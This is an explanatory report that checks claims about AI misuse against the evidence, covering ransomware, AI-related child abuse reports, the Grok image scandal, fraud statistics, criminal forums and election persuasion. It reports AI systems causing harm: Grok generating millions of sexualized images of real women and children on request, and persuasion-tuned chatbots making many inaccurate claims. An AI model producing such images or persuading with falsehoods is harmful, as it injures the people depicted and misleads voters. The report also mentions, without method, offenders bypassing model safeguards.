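Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker et al., 2025), an April 2025 working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security, stated that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". The exact figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks.

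Siegel and colleagues reached their figure by labelling eight ransomware groups "AI-enabled" and counting every attack those groups made in 2024 as AI-driven. By this method, if one member of LockBit, the largest group, had once asked a chatbot to translate a message, all 815 LockBit attacks would have counted.

The evidence for some of the labels was also thin. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page with the phrase "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its title, which is a prediction and not evidence about the group's attacks in 2024. The label is easier to defend for FunkSec, which the security company Check Point had described as an AI-powered group, but FunkSec carried out only 74 of the attacks, or less than 3%.

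The total was also wrong. The figure of 2,811 equals the sum of the 2024 attacks in the paper's table of ten ransomware groups, and it omits attacks by all other groups. The 80.83% is therefore eight groups' share of the attacks by those ten. The table's heading describes all ten as "AI associated", which would make the share 100%.

MIT Sloan promoted the finding in a blog post, and several news outlets repeated it. According to Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, TechRadar reported that only 20% of ransomware was not powered by AI. Months later the researcher Kevin Beaumont, who soon also criticized Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign, attacked the paper publicly. He wrote that companies investigating break-ins keep finding the same causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak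 in 2017, ridiculed the paper, which lists WannaCry as an example of an AI-powered attack.

MIT Sloan then took the paper down and gave the blog post a more neutral title. Techzine reports that Siegel promised a revised version and said the aim had been to draw attention to attackers' growing use of AI. Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration and had two MIT professors on its board.

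The 80% claim was unsupported when the paper made it. Beaumont's reply that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing" is also too strong, because an intruder who got in with a stolen password may still have used a chatbot to help write the ransomware. Anthropic's records show that some criminals use its models to write malicious software, but nobody knows what share of ransomware attacks involves such help.

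### Reports of AI-related child abuse material

US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports on to the police. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports related to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

In July 2025, a New York Times headline said that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were "Flooding the Internet". NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The public didn't know what Amazon's reports contained until January 2026, when Bloomberg discovered that the company had been scanning its AI training data and reporting files that matched a database of known abuse images, as Riana Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Amazon said that none of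 its reports concerned AI-generated material.

At least 78% of the half-year total therefore did not involve AI-made images. Amazon had also set its scanner to match files loosely, which it said produced "a high percentage of false positives", so many of the files may not have shown abuse.

NCMEC's reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI", and companies ticked it for anything from a newly generated image to an old photograph in training data, so a ticked box did not reliably mean that the material was AI-generated. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now gives a breakdown for all of 2025.

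| What the reports concerned | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, with no information police could act on | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material in other companies' training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated abuse material | more than 7,000 |
| Users trying to make it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | more than 30,000 |
| Users altering an abuse file with AI, or otherwise using AI on it, with no text prompt | more than 145,000 |
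| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | more than 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little detail to say what it was | more than 133,000 |

Training data thus accounts for roughly three-quarters of the reports, while confirmed cases of users making or possessing AI-generated material make up about 0.5%. The problem still isn't tiny. Even without Amazon's reports, the 2025 count is several times the count for all of 2024, although companies may also have become better at noticing such cases.

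Companies also miss a lot of AI-made material. Between 2023 and 2025, they labeled about 11,000 of their reported files as AI-generated, while NCMEC's own staff identified more than 158,000. Even if all 158,000 had arrived in 2025, they would have been about 0.3% of the 61.8 million files NCMEC received that year. NCMEC says investigators identified more than 275 children who were direct victims of AI-generated material in 2024 and 2025. The offender was often someone the child knew.

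The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse material and has it removed, counts only material that its analysts have assessed. Its figures are therefore much more reliable evidence that AI-made material exists, but the growth rates it reports vary widely.

| What the foundation counted | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images and videos | about 7,000 | 8,029 | 14% |
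| Reports containing AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | 154% |
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,440 | 26,362% |

The first row comes from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), and its 2024 figure was calculated from the percentage. The second row comes from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) publicised the figure in the third row, and The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives the count of 13 videos on which that figure is based.

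All three percentages are correct. The largest is so high mainly because the technique was new and the earlier count was only 13. If the first and third rows cover the same material, the number of still images fell by about a third. The severity of the videos is more informative than their growth rate, because 2,230 of the 3,440 were in the most extreme category under British law.

The foundation's analysts confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse material of all kinds in 2025, so reports with AI-generated material were fewer than 1 in 600. These figures cover only what the analysts found, and nobody knows how much they missed. IWF also warns in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that the same child may appear many times, so the number of images doesn't show how many victims there are.

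### The Grok scandal

Images from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were easier to count because Grok posted them publicly on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, Grok posted them in nine days.

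The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period and, with the help of AI, classified 12,995 (65%) as sexualized, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

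With a sample that large, chance would put the 3 million estimate off by only about 30,000. The figure for children is based on roughly 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000. The definition creates more uncertainty than chance does, because the center counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, and some of the adults may have been fictional or may have consented to the images.

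Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the center had not examined the prompts or the original photographs, or determined whether the people shown had consented. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-written summary, called all 3 million images "non-consensual", which overstates what the center found. But even if only one image in ten showed a real person who had not consented, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

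This is also one of the few cases with some evidence of what AI added. Image editing already existed, and *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of criminal forums, quotes a seller who charged $1 for each fake nude in 2023. Buyers had to find such a seller and pay. On X, anyone could publicly ask Grok for such images until the company limited the feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January and restricted it further a few days later.

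### Fraud forecasts and fraud complaints

The best-known fraud figure is a May 2024 forecast by the consulting firm Deloitte that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. According to AI CERTs, a training company, Deloitte's analysts scored 26 types of crime for AI risk and ran simulations, and $40 billion was the most aggressive of three scenarios. A Philadelphia Fed article still cited the forecast in 2026.

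Both of Deloitte's figures, including the $40 billion forecast, cover all fraud, not only fraud that uses AI. The FBI received reports of $20.9 billion in losses from all online crime in 2025, compared with the roughly $21.4 billion that growth at Deloitte's rate of 32% a year would have produced. If the two measures are comparable, the forecast has been fairly accurate so far, but this is not evidence that AI caused the growth.

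The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in its report for 2025. According to PPC Land, there were 22,364 such complaints, with $893 million in losses, or about 2% of all complaints and about 4% of all losses. The table compares AI-related losses for each type of crime with the total losses from IC3, the FBI's complaint centre.

| Type of crime | Losses in complaints that mention AI | All reported losses | Share |
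|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier) | $30 million | $3 billion | 1% |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 1% |
| Romance scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| Fake jobs and job applicants | almost $13 million | $363 million | 4% |

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentions AI. Many victims can't tell whether AI was used, so the figure is probably too low, as the FBI says in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Some victims may also blame AI wrongly. The FBI also said that the gap between $632 million and $8.6 billion demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, but the gap would look the same if most of those scams had used no AI. The FBI has no earlier year for comparison, so its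 figures can't yet show a trend.

The $893 million figure includes victims who would have lost their money to an ordinary scam, so it does not measure the harm that AI caused. Fake emergency calls from relatives, the voice-cloning scam that the FBI singles out, account for a little over $5 million of it. Single cases can be larger, as when an employee in Hong Kong sent fraudsters $25 million in January 2024 after a video call with deepfakes of her colleagues.

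The Consumer Federation of America tried to correct for unreported crimes. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) says the group put AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's AI figure, and the group applied the same factor to all online crime. Its estimate therefore assumes that victims of AI scams are as likely to report them as victims of other online crimes, and it can't correct for victims who didn't notice that AI was used.

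Growth rates from the security industry are even harder to use. ID Tech Wire repeats that deepfake incidents in financial technology rose by 700% in 2023, without saying how many there were. The withdrawn ransomware paper says that "AI-generated phishing emails have increased by over 1,000% since 2022". (Phishing means tricking people into clicking a harmful link or giving up a password.) The paper's source is a press release from the email security company SlashNext. The release's title reports a 1,265% increase in phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT and calls this a sign of cybercrime fuelled by generative AI, but the percentage is for phishing emails in general. Siegel and colleagues presented it as a figure for emails written by AI.

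Controlled trials can test whether AI makes phishing more effective. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (December 2024), researchers emailed volunteers a link and recorded who clicked it.

| Who wrote the email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control emails | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human corrections | 56% |

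AI-written phishing emails did no better in the trial than emails written by human experts, although a headline could still say that AI makes phishing four and a half times as effective. AI produced expert-level emails without the expert's labour, which would let a beginner write convincing messages and let a professional send far more of them. The trial measured clicks, which a fraudster still has to turn into money.

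A smaller pilot, *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), compared personalised text messages written by GPT-4 with ones written by people. It had only 25 targets, too few to detect a modest difference. The trials make it plausible that AI has increased fraud, but they can't show by how much.

### What offenders say to each other

Criminal forums provide evidence about offenders that doesn't depend on victims noticing AI or companies catching their users. Hughes and colleagues searched a collection of more than 100 million posts and found 97,895 possibly relevant threads from November 2022 to December 2025. They read about 3,200 of these threads closely, and one of the researchers went through a further 20,000 discussions. They later extended the data to July 2026.

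They found little sign that AI had disrupted the hacking side of cybercrime. Beginners gained little from it because ready-made attack tools were already easy to obtain, and people who could program used it much as legitimate programmers do. Forum members talked excitedly about "dark AI" products such as WormGPT, which sellers advertised as chatbots without safeguards, but hardly anyone reported success with them. The apparent makers of one product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

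AI mattered more in businesses that were already automated and earned little per victim, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. But some romance scammers complained that lonely people now talked to chatbots instead of to them.

In 2026 many more forum members began using Claude for programming, mostly to write ordinary software rather than attack tools. Ways to bypass the leading models' safeguards had become harder to find and often stopped working within days. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards slow large-scale misuse, and their main advice to officials is "don't panic".

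That advice fits the offenders in the study. But the forums are open to anyone, so they provide little evidence about closed groups or state hackers, and people with a profitable method have good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that a method that worked well would normally lead to a trade in tools and tutorials, and they found hardly any. This argument is reasonable for ordinary cybercriminals but weaker for groups like the ones in Anthropic's threat reports, which build their own software and don't need to sell it.

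In the same study, an AI model used to pick out relevant threads returned mostly long discussions of AI-assisted programming, but random samples showed that other uses were far more common. Anyone who had relied on the first sample would have concluded that AI-assisted programming was transforming cybercrime.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examined nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a large dark web forum. Of 373,024 posts and comments from 2018 to January 2026, 1,102 (0.30%) contained a term such as "ChatGPT" or "deepfake". More than 60% of these were in the hacking community, and eight were in the communities about attacking banks and laundering the proceeds.

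The monthly number of mentions rose twentyfold after the release of ChatGPT, from 1.4 to 29. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude in their abstract that AI "saturates" the communities where offenders share knowledge. This is overstated, because even in the hacking community only about 1% of posts and comments mentioned AI. The number of mentions also doesn't measure use. Someone may name ChatGPT only to complain about it, and a fraudster who uses it every day may never mention it.

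### Overstated, neglected and uncounted harms

The two most inflated numbers were the share of ransomware attacks driven by AI and the number of AI-generated abuse images underlying the American reports. There was almost no evidence for the ransomware figure. The problem of AI-generated abuse images was smaller than the reports suggested, but it was serious and growing.

Fake sexual images of real people deserved more attention than they got before January 2026. Sellers were openly offering fake nudes in 2023, and Hughes and colleagues consider harassment a more urgent concern than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* records that in the first half of 2026, British children filed 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of the images may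 not have involved AI, but the children were being humiliated or blackmailed with tools that anyone can use.

There is no reliable figure for the share of fraud and ransomware that involves AI. Better reporting forms would help only a little, because victims seldom know how the criminal worked. Investigators could get a better estimate by checking offenders' devices and chatbot accounts in a random sample of solved cases. This would show how often criminals used AI, but estimating the losses AI added would also require a comparison with similar criminals who worked without it.

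## Election interference and political persuasion

Election officials count votes but don't record why people voted as they did. If a fake video changed a few thousand votes in a close race, the totals would look like those of any other close race. Evidence on whether AI has affected an election is therefore indirect, and consists mainly of counts of AI-made material and experiments on persuasion.

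### The forecasts for 2024

In July 2023, Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* reported that many experts expected "a near-certain rise in misinformation". It also cited estimates that AI could soon produce 99% or more of the information on the internet.

The following January, the World Economic Forum (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, when almost three billion people were due to vote. On another page, the Forum said the growing concern was "in large part driven by the potential for AI" to flood information systems with false stories.

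The ranking came from a survey in which 1,490 experts from academia, business, government and other fields rated how severe various risks would be, according to IISD's *Misinformation, Polarization Among Top Short-Term Risks*. The experts rated all false information, including the kind people make without AI, and did not estimate the probability that AI would change the result of an election. The ranking was good evidence that many well-informed people were worried, but not that they were right.

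*Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that fears of AI making misinformation more plentiful, better made and more personal are overblown. More misinformation makes little difference if people already ignore most of what exists. Better production can even be a drawback for someone who wants a video to look authentic, according to a summary in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*. AI also does little to improve the systems that deliver messages to selected voters, and nobody had yet shown that AI would write more persuasive messages. That last point was accurate in 2023, but it was the one most likely to go out of date.

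### What observers counted afterwards

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. The cases came from a database compiled by the magazine WIRED. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to read out messages he had typed. The other 39 cases included four financial scams.

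For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making a similar fake without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Few other counts of AI misuse include such a comparison.

The best-known fake of 2024 was a telephone call in January that imitated President Biden's voice and asked people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The street magician who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a human impersonator could have recorded the same message. The low cost would matter more to someone who wanted thousands of different recordings, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the hard part is getting misinformation in front of people, and that AI doesn't make this cheaper.

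The WIRED database contains only cases that somebody noticed, so it would omit most AI-written text, which is hard to recognise, and any forgery that fooled everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many entries may be missing, though a list kept by the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, had only 133 entries over a somewhat longer period. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that misinformation about the American election used "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI. Cheap fakes are misleading material made without AI, such as a video slowed down to make a speaker sound drunk.

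Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found 16 cases of AI-made material going viral in the 2024 British general election and 11 in that year's European Parliament and French elections. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* cites the total of 27 and reports that the people who saw this material mostly agreed with it already. The count leaves out material that circulated in private groups or reached a small, targeted audience.

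In its later review of the American election, the institute found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result, but it also said there was too little data on how such material affects voters. A subheading in VICE's article, "AI Deepfakes Didn't Sway the 2024 Election", goes further than that evidence supports.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during the year's major elections. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers choose which posts to examine and may not recognise AI content. A small share of a very large total can also still be a large number of posts.

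These counts have different weaknesses, but all of them were low, so a flood of fake images and videos probably didn't go unnoticed in 2024. Forecasts of such a flood were overstated. The counts can't rule out a small effect on votes, though. Polls can't either, because they often miss a result by two or three percentage points, and an AI effect of half a point would be lost in that error.

AI may also have had effects that didn't involve changing anyone's vote. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, told PolitiFact that deepfakes had stirred up "partisan animus", apparently quite effectively. But PolitiFact also quotes security specialist Bruce Schneier as saying that AI did not drive two of the main falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. Kapoor and Narayanan's 78 cases are good evidence that AI added little to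 the deceptions people know about, but the subtitle of their essay, "Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem", goes further than those cases can support.

### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

The counts mostly covered images, recordings and videos. A chatbot can also argue with a voter and answer objections, and two large studies published in December 2025 measured how persuasive this is.

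*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings of people who had discussed the statement with a chatbot to those of people who had not. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Roughly 40% of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

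The researchers estimated that a chatbot optimised for persuasion would shift people's agreement with a statement by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who disagreed at the start. Someone who moves from 20 to 36 still disagrees with the statement, so a 16-point shift doesn't mean that 16% of people changed sides.

Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little, as Simon, Altay and Mercier would have expected. Giving people a lot of facts and evidence worked best.

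Many of those facts were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated about 19% of them as more inaccurate than accurate, compared with about 30% for the most persuasive configuration. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. It is more likely that models get more facts wrong when they have to produce so many than that falsehoods persuade better than facts, because telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

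In the second study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*), Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in a real election.

| Election | Participants | Effect on people who leaned the other way |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Harris, 1.5 points towards Trump |
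| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | about 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | about 10 points |

The American figures are points on a 100-point scale of preference. The shift towards Harris was about four times the effect of political advertisements that researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. Effects were smaller in the United States, possibly because Americans had already made up their minds about Trump. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

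### Why the effects may not appear in an election

Participants in these studies were paid to have a whole conversation with a chatbot. A campaign has to find people who will have one without pay, and the voters it most wants to persuade have the least reason to do so.

Suppose 1% of voters talk to the other side's chatbot and 5% of them switch candidates as a result. Then 0.05% of all voters change sides, and the gap between the two candidates changes by 0.1 percentage points, enough to decide only an extremely close race. If half of all voters had such a conversation and switched at the same rate, the gap would change by 5 points.

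The Social Science Research Council notes that three presidential campaigns in the 2024 cycle, those of Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., offered voters a chatbot version of the candidate. OpenAI suspended the Phillips and Kennedy chatbots, although Kennedy's returned with another company's model. None of the three candidates came close to winning. By 2026, candidates were using AI to personalise messages to voters, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. These messages reach more people than a chatbot on a campaign website does, but they lack the conversation that made the experimental chatbots effective.

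Participants in the experiments heard from only one side and gave their opinions soon afterwards. In a real campaign, opponents respond and may use chatbots of their own. A conversation in September would also have lost much of its effect by November. The experiments measured preferences stated in surveys, not votes.

Finding an audience would be much easier through a chatbot that people already used. The owner of a trusted assistant could slant its answers, and users might return to it every day. The two studies did not test this, so their results could understate the effect of a year of slanted answers.

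The available evidence on ordinary chatbots is more reassuring. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that they consistently disputed election conspiracy theories.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Forecasts of AI election interference returned before the American midterms of November 2026. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) noted that 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election" and repeated the warning for the midterms.

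This time AI was easy to find, mostly in the campaigns' own advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, kept a running count of AI-generated ads and the spending on them. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026), written by the project's directors, describes an early version of the count. The table combines figures from the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026); Greenwood (2026), *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*; and Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, which cites the journalism institute Poynter.

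| Date in 2026 | AI ads identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | at least $137 million |
| After the election | not given | $187 million |

Deck adds that the final figure was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 cycle, which implies a 2024 total of only about $62,000. It is more useful to compare the final figure with spending on all political advertising, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026). If the two totals cover similar kinds of advertising, known AI ads accounted for less than 3% of the spending.

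The true share was probably higher, because campaigns can use AI in ways that nobody would notice. The Wesleyan Media Project counted an ad if it carried an AI disclaimer, if the press or an ad-tracking company had reported that it used AI, or if the project's own staff spotted AI and confirmed it. In the September count, 69% of the ads had no disclaimer. The real percentage without one was probably higher, because the researchers had searched for disclaimers, which made ads without them harder to find. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported more than 70% in October.

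The count includes ads that campaigns merely "enhanced" with AI, so an AI ad isn't necessarily deceptive. About 80% of the ads in the September count came from Republican candidates or groups supporting them. Deck puts the Republican share at 90% after the election.

PolitiFact reported that AI ads from a group called Citizens for Sanity had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook in June, during the Texas Senate race. One person who sees an ad five times counts as five impressions. That figure doesn't measure whether the ads changed any votes, and the article quoted an assessment that the actual impact "remains to be seen".

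Some observers thought the ads might backfire. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Sarah Kreps, director of a technology policy institute at Cornell University, said that distrust of AI was one thing the left and right agreed on. She thought Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate in Texas, would have done better to let "the quotes speak for themselves". In the same article, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor argued that an ad can affect viewers' emotions even when they know it is synthetic. If so, a disclaimer wouldn't remove all of its influence.

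Local races offer a few anecdotes. The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* describes three candidates for a school board near Columbus, Ohio, who in 2025 published AI-made clips of their opponents saying outrageous things. All three lost, though they might have lost anyway. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* discusses the AI videos that supported Spencer Pratt's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles. It speculates that such videos mainly spread among influencers who already like the candidate, which can bring in donations and followers without winning many local votes.

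Safeguards were also weak. The Brennan Center found in October that major AI models would still create images supporting false claims about elections. This finding concerns what the models can do, and it is consistent with the wide availability of such tools in 2026. Covert foreign operations also continued, including an Iranian one that placed articles by invented journalists in real news outlets.

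By 2026, it was wrong to dismiss the use of AI in elections as imaginary, but the claim that AI decides elections was still unsupported. The forecasts for 2024 had concentrated on anonymous "bad actors", whereas much of the visible AI material in 2026 came from political groups that paid to show it. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that better technology wouldn't make AI disinformation much more effective. The advertising figures don't test that prediction, but the persuasion experiments are a reason to doubt it if campaigns can get voters to talk to chatbots.

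### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Deepfakes can help a dishonest politician even if nobody believes them. Once people know that AI can fabricate a recording, someone caught on a real one can call it a fake. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, told Axios that this worried him more than the possibility that people would be "duped by something that is AI generated".

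Politicians have already dismissed real images as AI-generated. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to create the crowd in a photograph taken at an airport near Detroit. Other pictures and videos of the event, and thousands of witnesses, contradicted him. A similar claim about a recording made in a private room would be much harder to disprove.

*The Liar's Dividend*, a study of more than 15,000 American adults by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, tested whether politicians can regain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. Participants learned about real political scandals, and some then read a denial of this kind from the politician. The denials won back some support when people had only read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had watched a video of it.

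The liar's dividend is therefore real for written reports. The study's results for video were reassuring, but the researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could make a convincing fake video in minutes. Viewers may now find it easier to believe that a real video is fake. *Don't Panic Yet*, a Knight Institute review of AI and elections, raises the concern that alarming talk about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy.

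Voters also can't rely on chatbots to detect AI-made media. Ahmed reports that most chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had created the material themselves.

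## Why public claims depart from the evidence

Many mistaken claims about AI misuse start from a fairly accurate source. Anyone can compare the source with the later version and document that the claim changed. Establishing why it changed is harder, because that depends on what the writer knew and wanted. Most explanations based on motive are therefore conjecture, even when the error is obvious.

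### From the study to the headline

The best-documented cause of overstatement is that press releases and headlines leave out a paper's qualifiers. King's College London, for example, announced that AI could "create" weapons after a program had produced a list of molecules.

Researchers have measured exaggeration in health news. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. They found that 40% of the releases gave stronger advice than the paper, 33% made stronger causal claims, and 36% drew stronger conclusions about people from animal or cell research. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study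 with releases from 2014 and 2015. The table shows the share of news stories that exaggerated.

| Type of exaggeration | Release exaggerated (2011) | Release did not (2011) | Release exaggerated (2014–15) | Release did not (2014–15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause and effect | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to humans | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The link held for two of the three types but not for exaggerated advice, which Bratton and colleagues suspect they defined poorly. The studies can't prove that the releases misled the journalists, since the journalists and the people who wrote the releases may have misread the paper in the same way.

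Exaggeration did not clearly increase coverage. In the first study, 57% of releases with inflated causal claims led to news stories, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. A Dutch study, however, found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage. Caveats did not appear to reduce coverage in the first study, where 69% of releases that qualified their causal claims made the news, compared with 51% of those that didn't. Press offices can also improve. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found fewer inflated causal claims after the first results came out.

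These percentages may not apply to AI. An AI company often writes both the study and the announcement, and no journal reviews them, so readers may not have a more careful account to compare with the headline.

Public claims also depart from the evidence because people report a capability as if it were use, or a test as if it were real work. eWeek, for example, described models' answers to virology questions as performance in "laboratory tasks". The essay *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* uses the term "evidence mismatch" for the general error of treating evidence for one thing as evidence for another.

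Careful writers can also misstate what a source reported. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina explains well why laboratory work still limits what AI can do. But she also writes that someone used Claude "to help bird flu adapt" so that it could spread more easily between mammals. Anthropic had described research into how bird flu adapts and had not accused the scientist involved of wanting to cause harm.

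### What news coverage emphasises

Content analyses don't show that the press is unusually frightened of AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to classify 12,924 English-language articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East. An estimated 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions, and North American stories about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson. But 40.8% of North American articles on other subjects were also negative. The gap in cautionary lessons fell to 5 points after adjusting for how negative each article was, so much of the caution may come from the general habits of North American journalism.

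*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 articles from 27 countries that described harm from AI. Deception and manipulation, especially in politics, appeared in 18.5% of them, and threats to humanity's existence in 7.2%.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same researchers looked at six countries and found that the share of such articles featuring malicious use ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia. Among American outlets, right-wing outlets had the highest share, 43.1%. However, the category included complaints that the government was misusing AI to "make AI woke", so the figure doesn't measure attention to crime or weapons. The researchers found very few articles in left-wing outlets about AI advising terrorists on biological weapons.

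All three collections of articles end in 2024, before the Mythos Preview announcement and the best-known threat reports. The studies measured tone and subject matter but did not check the articles against the evidence, so they don't show how often the press exaggerates misuse.

Nielsen, a professor of political communication, reviewed earlier studies and concluded that AI coverage tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims at face value. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), an analysis of three American dailies, found that the tone was mostly cautious but more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. These findings are compatible, because a reporter who depends on a company for information may write an optimistic story when the company launches a product and an alarming one when it issues a warning.

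### A citation trail on bioterrorism

A weak claim can also gain authority as people cite it, because few readers look up the source. The figure for AI-written phishing emails in the withdrawn MIT ransomware paper, for instance, came from a press release about phishing in general.

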